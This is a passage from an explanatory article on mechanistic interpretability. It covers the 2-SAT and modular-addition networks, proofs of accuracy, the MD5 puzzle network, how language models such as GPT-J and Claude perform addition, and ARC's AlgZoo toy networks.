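- Prefix replaceability: putting all the steps so far into the network leaves its answer unchanged.

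The prefix versions are needed because errors can accumulate. If three steps are each wrong on 5% of inputs and their errors are independent, at least one step is wrong on about 14% of inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Their formulas had ten clauses and at most five variables, so there were at most 32 choices to try. The transformer was 99.76% accurate.

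They concluded that the first layer groups the symbols into clauses, and that 34 neurons in the second layer evaluate the formula under different assignments of values to its variables. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network classifies the formula as satisfiable. The network thus seems to use brute force.

The explanation of the first layer identified the right clauses in all 80,000 test formulas. But replacing the layer with this explanation changed up to 4.2% of the network's answers, so the real layer passes on some information that the list of clauses leaves out.

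For the 34 neurons, they compared two explanations. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of choices and becomes active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which can also express cases where satisfying the formula in a particular way makes a neuron less active. Palumbo and colleagues report these upper limits on the error rates, with 95% confidence:

| Test | Simple lists | Decision trees |
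|---|---|---|
| Formulas for which the predicted on-off states are wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Answers that change when the explanation replaces the network up to these neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| The same replacement without boosted activations | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The simple lists predict the neurons' behavior less accurately but preserve the network's answers better. An analyst who relied only on replacement would therefore choose the less accurate account of the neurons. The low error rates in the middle row also depend on setting each active neuron to 2, well above the researchers' 0.5 threshold for counting it as active. This higher value makes the later calculation more tolerant of mistakes.

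Palumbo and colleagues also checked Nanda and colleagues' explanation of how a network adds modulo 113. They point out that the original evidence covered individual components but did not test whether errors accumulate from one step to the next. They found no mismatches in their new test, which puts the error rate below 0.034% with 95% confidence.

That result depends on how they compared the intermediate values, which are continuous. For the second step, they treated two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything that followed. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the explanation failed on every input. The wave formulas therefore explain the network's answers but don't closely reproduce its internal values.

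### Proofs that bound accuracy

Testing the axioms on a sample gives estimated error rates. A proof can guarantee a minimum accuracy over all inputs, and a good explanation can make that proof much shorter than one that checks every case.

For example, suppose training produced a parity network in which every weight into the hidden layer is within 0.009 of its ideal value of 1 or 0, and everything else is exact. With ten inputs, each hidden unit's weighted sum is off by at most 10 × 0.009 = 0.09. ReLU cannot enlarge this error, and the output weights multiply the errors of the three units by 1, 2 and 2, so the output f is off by at most 5 × 0.09 = 0.45. Since f should be 0 or 1 and the threshold is ½, the network answers correctly on every input.

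This argument requires checking 30 weights instead of 1,024 inputs, and the saving is much larger for longer inputs. However, if the weights could be off by 0.02, the same calculation would allow an error of 1 and prove nothing, even if the errors usually cancelled and the network never made a mistake.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works, but takes the most computation. They found that shorter proofs required more knowledge of the mechanism, and that a more faithful account of it gave a tighter bound. Small errors with no apparent structure were a major obstacle, because a proof must allow for them adding up in the worst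 possible way.

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied networks that perform modular addition. The difficult part to verify is the ReLU layer, because a simple proof would require running it on every pair of residues. They found that in networks using the pizza method, this layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. They aimed to use this description to bound the layer's error in time proportional to the number of weights.

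In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used proofs to assess the competing explanations of group networks based on matrices and on cosets. They studied networks that combine reorderings of five items. Using their own explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for a little under half of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. They could not get a useful lower bound on accuracy from the earlier explanations alone. This is evidence that the earlier explanations were incomplete, though a clumsy proof of a correct explanation can also give a weak bound.

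### A hand-built network that computes MD5

The trading firm Jane Street created a test of these methods by designing a network by hand and publishing it as a puzzle. Solvers received all the weights and had to work out what the network did. It outputs 0 for almost every text input. The designers built it to compute MD5, a hash function that turns a message into 16 bytes and is meant to be impossible to reverse. The network outputs 1 only if these bytes match a stored value.

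Jane Street describes how a university student named Alex solved it. He noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, which meant that nobody had trained the network, and began with the last two layers. For each byte v, they compute

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1),

where x is a stored number. This is 1 if v equals x and 0 for any other whole number. The final unit adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it is active only if all 16 bytes match.

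Alex then tried to find a suitable input automatically. He converted the network into a set of constraints for a solver and simplified it by merging units that only passed values along. This reduced about two million units to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish. After working out the range of values each unit could take, he switched to a solver for true-or-false variables. It reduced the problem from 200,000 variables to 20,000 and then got no further. The simplifications had removed the wiring around the hash function but left the function itself, which is designed to resist this kind of search.

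He considered what kind of function would make a solver fail and suspected a hash function, because hashes are hard to reverse. The layer widths also repeated in 32 identical blocks, as one might expect from a hash function. He fed text into the network and compared the values just before its final comparison with several common hashes of the same text, computed by other programs. Only MD5 matched. A 16-byte match is very unlikely by chance, so this was strong evidence that the network computes MD5 on texts like those he tried.

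It did not show what the network does on other texts. Alex found that the network did not output the correct MD5 hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. To find out why, he recorded the intermediate values of a normal MD5 program and searched the network for neurons with the same values. He followed these through the layers to the first point where the two calculations differed.

The error was in the first seven layers, which store the length of the message in bits. A byte can hold numbers up to 255, so larger lengths need several bytes. A message of 48 characters has 384 bits, which MD5 stores as 128, 1, 0, 0, because 128 + 1 × 256 = 384. The network stored 384, 0, 0, 0, and the incorrect number affected several later steps. Once Alex understood this, he could write a modified version of MD5 that matched the network on long inputs too.

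He assumed that the error was a deliberate clue and wrote to Jane Street, who told him it was unintentional. The hidden text was simply two English words, and trying pairs from a large enough word list produced the stored hash. His earlier attempt had failed because he had used only the 10,000 most common words.

The designers were wrong about what their network computed, even though they knew every weight. Short texts gave them no reason to doubt that it computed MD5, but the network accepts texts of up to 55 characters, and almost all possible texts are near that length. Among texts made only of lower-case letters and spaces, about one in 10³³ has 32 characters or fewer.

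## How far the methods carry to larger models

Alex could check his answer to the MD5 puzzle because MD5 is a published function. In most of the successful cases so far, the analyst also knew the rule or could guess it. Nanda and colleagues could run their network on every possible input, because there are only 12,769 pairs of residues modulo 113, and Fourier analysis suits modular addition well. Their network only did modular addition, so one rule could account for nearly all its behaviour.

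Most of this is missing in a large language model, a transformer with billions of weights trained to predict the next word in ordinary text. Nobody has a formula for the next word, the possible inputs are practically endless, and the same weights are used to translate, write code and answer history questions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar circuits recur across networks and tasks. If it holds, findings from toy networks may carry over to large ones.

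Arithmetic is a direct test of how far these methods carry to larger models. An analyst can ask a language model to add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and check all 10,000 answers, but does not know which procedure the model learned from text, or whether it uses only one.

### Fast and slow waves

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased as questions, until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They then split each layer's contribution to the logits into waves. A few fast waves stood out, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Some layers also had strong slow waves, with periods of up to 520.

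Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so it is not obvious why waves should help. Take 15 + 93 = 108, and suppose that every wave peaks at 108 and that the fast ones have equal weight:

| Candidate answer | 98 | 103 | 107 | 108 | 109 | 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 | 3 | −1 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.12 | 3 |
| Wave with period 520 | 0.9927 | 0.9982 | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.9927 |

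The fast waves pick out numbers that end in 8 but do not distinguish 98 from 108. The slow wave separates 108 from 98, in favour of 108, but barely separates it from 107, so it takes both kinds of wave to single out 108 as the answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing slow or fast waves from the outputs of the attention layers, of the MLP layers (the layers of hidden units), or of both. Accuracy changed as follows:

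| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 without slow waves in the MLP layers, and by less than 6 without fast waves in the attention layers. The example above predicts both kinds of error, so these errors are better evidence than the drop in accuracy alone. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly determine its last digit. The division is not strict, because each kind of layer can partly make up for the other. Removing the fast waves lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points if done only in the attention layers and by 2 if done only in the MLP layers, but by 73 if done in both.

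The waves come from the model's original training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from random weights on sums, it had no strong fast waves, reached only 94.4% accuracy and was often off by one. GPT-2-small reached 54% from random weights, but 100% when they gave it number embeddings from a model trained on text. The LWE attacks improved in a similar way when researchers placed the residues on a circle from the start.

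They also looked at the mistakes of models whose internals they could not inspect. When GPT-4 got one of their sums wrong, its answer was always off by a multiple of 10. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4 adds using waves, because forgetting a carry in schoolbook addition also gives an answer off by a multiple of 10.

### Numbers on a helix

Zhou and colleagues' main experiments used a model with extra training on sums, and that training could have shaped the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar waves in three models trained only on general text. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, with six to eight billion weights each, got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of 10,000 sums right.

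"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" models the activations for a number a as a weighted combination of a itself and the waves cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Here four circles, one for each period, share the line given by a.

To test whether the model uses this shape, they ran it on a sum with a different first number, patched in the activations that the formula gives for a, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer for a rose. For GPT-J, the largest effects at any layer were:

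| Activations patched in | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| The model's real activations for a | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix thus reproduces 86% of the effect of the real activations. As a control, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in random order, and it had no such effect. The helix fitted less well on other tasks, and did worse than the principal components when the model had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0, so it probably misses part of how the model represents numbers.

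Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that these models add with the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into logits. They also fitted waves to the inputs of the roughly 1% of GPT-J's neurons that matter most for addition. With all other neurons fixed at their averages, the fitted values gave about 75% of the accuracy of the real values.

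Kantamneni and Tegmark's main evidence for the clock is the helix for a + b, which they found at the last position in all three models. But a model that represents every number as a helix would probably represent the answer that way too, however it computed the answer. The clock also requires the model to multiply waves of a by waves of b, and they say they could not isolate this step.

### A bag of heuristics

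Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each push the answer in roughly the right direction, rather than a single algorithm.

Researchers first used patching to find which parts of Llama3-8B matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. When they kept only those parts and replaced the rest with average activations, the correct answer's logit kept 96% of its advantage over a model with every part averaged. This figure is weak evidence of how the model calculates, because the retained parts include most of the MLP layers. Within the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

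Nikankin and colleagues then plotted how each important neuron responds to different pairs of numbers. One neuron is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range, so it helps with 226 − 68 = 158. Other neurons respond to a property of one input, such as whether the first number is even. They matched 91% of the important neurons to a pattern of this kind. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because they chose the types of pattern by looking at the neurons and counted an overlap of at least 60% as a match.

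Removing neurons was a better test. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the problems where that heuristic applies, and by less on other problems. For individual problems, removing neurons from all the heuristics that apply lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that do not apply.

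The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, contrary to their prediction that it would make mistakes where too few heuristics apply. The neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong, which may explain the mistakes.

The heuristics also developed differently from the circuits in small networks. In Pythia-6.9B, they accumulated gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, with no sudden change like the one in grokking.

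### Rough and exact paths in Claude

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced another approach. Researchers train a more interpretable substitute for a model's MLP layers, then graph how the substitute's features (internal units that often have a recognisable meaning) influence one another on a given prompt.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and finds two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other works like a lookup table for the last digits, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so a model's own description can't replace examining its internal computation.

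The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. A volume of the journal *Polymer* appears in the year given by adding its number to 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9 while Claude was completing a citation to that volume, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

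A graph describes a single prompt, so it gives no overall figure to compare with those from the other studies. The substitute may also affect what researchers find. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a test on GPT-2's method for identifying the greater number. The test revealed interesting structure, but the mechanism differed in places from the one Hanna and colleagues described in 2023.

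### How much the accounts disagree

These accounts overlap considerably. In each, some parts of the model estimate the size of the answer and others compute its remainder modulo a small number. Suppose a neuron receives the wave cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) and becomes active above 0.5. It will respond whenever the sum ends in 4, 5 or 6. Kantamneni and Tegmark would correctly say that it reads the helix for a + b, and Nikankin and colleagues would also be right to call it a heuristic.

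Accounts differ on how the model gets from a and b to the sum. For last digits, a table with 100 entries gives the same results as adding angles, so no test on whole numbers can distinguish the two methods. Patching in an angle halfway between those for 6 and 7 might distinguish them. If the model adds angles, the angle for the answer should also move halfway to the next digit. If it uses a table, the answer should tend to jump from one digit to the next, although overlapping entries could smooth the jump.

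The results may not hold for every language model. Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Nikankin and colleagues, used only numbers that the models process as single tokens. A model that splits numbers into digits needs further steps to combine them. The newest models in these studies also date from 2024.

### A cipher without a bit-level rule

A network can also solve a cryptographic task without learning anything like a parity. Shen and Smith (2025), in *ALICE*, trained transformers to solve cryptograms, in which each letter of an English text stands for another letter. The training data contained only encrypted texts and their solutions. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible substitutions, or keys. The main network, with 85 million weights, got about 1% of characters wrong in texts shorter than 128 characters and 0.06% in longer ones. In a separate experiment, a network trained on 1,500 keys could solve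 texts with new keys, while one trained on 1,000 could not do so reliably.

Decryption with a known key needs only a table of 26 letters, but the network has to infer that table from the text. It can do this only because some letters and words are more common than others. Texts shorter than about 30 characters often have more than one plausible solution, and the network often made five or more errors on them.

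Shen and Smith trained linear probes to read the solution from each of the network's 12 layers. They compared the counts of single letters and of runs of up to eight letters in the probes' output with those in the true text. The single-letter counts matched well even in the early layers, but the counts of longer runs matched only in later layers. Shen and Smith conclude that the network first uses letter frequencies and then forms words, much as people do.

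A simpler explanation for this order is that a run of eight letters is right only if every letter in it is right. If errors are independent, a layer that gets 80% of letters right gets only 17% of eight-letter runs right, and one that gets 95% of letters right gets 66%. Longer runs would therefore improve late even if no layer processed words. A more direct test would be to shuffle the letters of a text before encrypting it, which keeps the letter frequencies but destroys the words. If the early layers rely on frequencies alone, their output should hardly change.

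One version of the network outputs its table of letters directly, so we can read the key it inferred. Like a correct selection mask, the table does not show how the network found the key.

### Tiny networks that resist explanation

ARC's *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. They perform simple tasks, but nobody knew beforehand what method training would find. ARC has mostly studied recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest:

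| Weights | Hidden units | Length of list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

ARC requires an explanation to let an analyst deduce the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. In practice, ARC checks whether the deduction is at least as precise as sampling with the same amount of computation. For full understanding, ARC also counts, in bits, the surprising facts that the analyst had to check or leave unexplained. The total should not exceed the number of bits of optimisation used to select the weights.

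For example, the smallest of these networks has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC showed that the difference between the network's two outputs is always a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive numbers a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. The network is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only when the inputs are almost equal. This gives an error rate of 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, which agrees with the measured rate. Estimating such a rare error by sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs.

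The whole argument required about 40 bits of checks: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing a₀ with a₁ in the four easy regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training.

The 432-weight network has too many regions for this method, so ARC instead worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do. After the network reads 3, 7 and 5, for example, one unit's value is roughly 2, the largest number minus the latest. Another does the same calculation but leaves out the 7, so its value is roughly 0. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand, but could not match most of the trained network's units to those in the hand-built one.

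Other people have since worked on the 432-weight network, and one reports that removing almost any unit badly reduces its accuracy. The parity networks were easier in this respect, since researchers could discard nearly all of the hidden units. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still described such networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

### What toy tasks show

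The number of weights alone does not determine how hard a network is to explain. The hidden layer of Nanda and colleagues' transformer has about 130,000 weights, 300 times as many as ARC's unexplained 432-weight network. But addition modulo a prime treats all residues alike, so waves at five frequencies describe nearly everything that matters in that layer. ARC has found no equally compact description of its network. ARC also holds explanations to a stricter standard than Nanda and colleagues did, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

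The toy studies were arguably useful. They led Kantamneni and Tegmark to look for circles and a clock in models trained on ordinary text. The two researchers found the circles and showed by patching that the models use them. Toy tasks also let researchers test their methods where they know the right answer.

However, researchers chose many of these tasks because they have neat solutions. Nikankin and colleagues doubt that findings from specialised toy models extend to general-purpose models or to other arithmetic operations. The waves in language models are not clear evidence of universality, because their periods of 2, 5 and 10 probably come from people writing numbers in base ten. Modular addition networks instead end up using a few seemingly arbitrary frequencies.

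The successes on toy tasks show that the methods can find a simple rule when a network uses one. Researchers did not choose those tasks at random, so the results cannot show how often the methods would succeed on a network whose procedure nobody can guess. AlgZoo is more informative about this, although ARC presents AlgZoo's networks as challenging test cases, so they may be harder than average.

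Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand language models completely will have to master these small networks first, since language models can easily do the same tasks. Some uses require much less understanding. For example, Anthropic's researchers changed the year Claude predicted from 1995 to 1998 without knowing how the rest of the model works.
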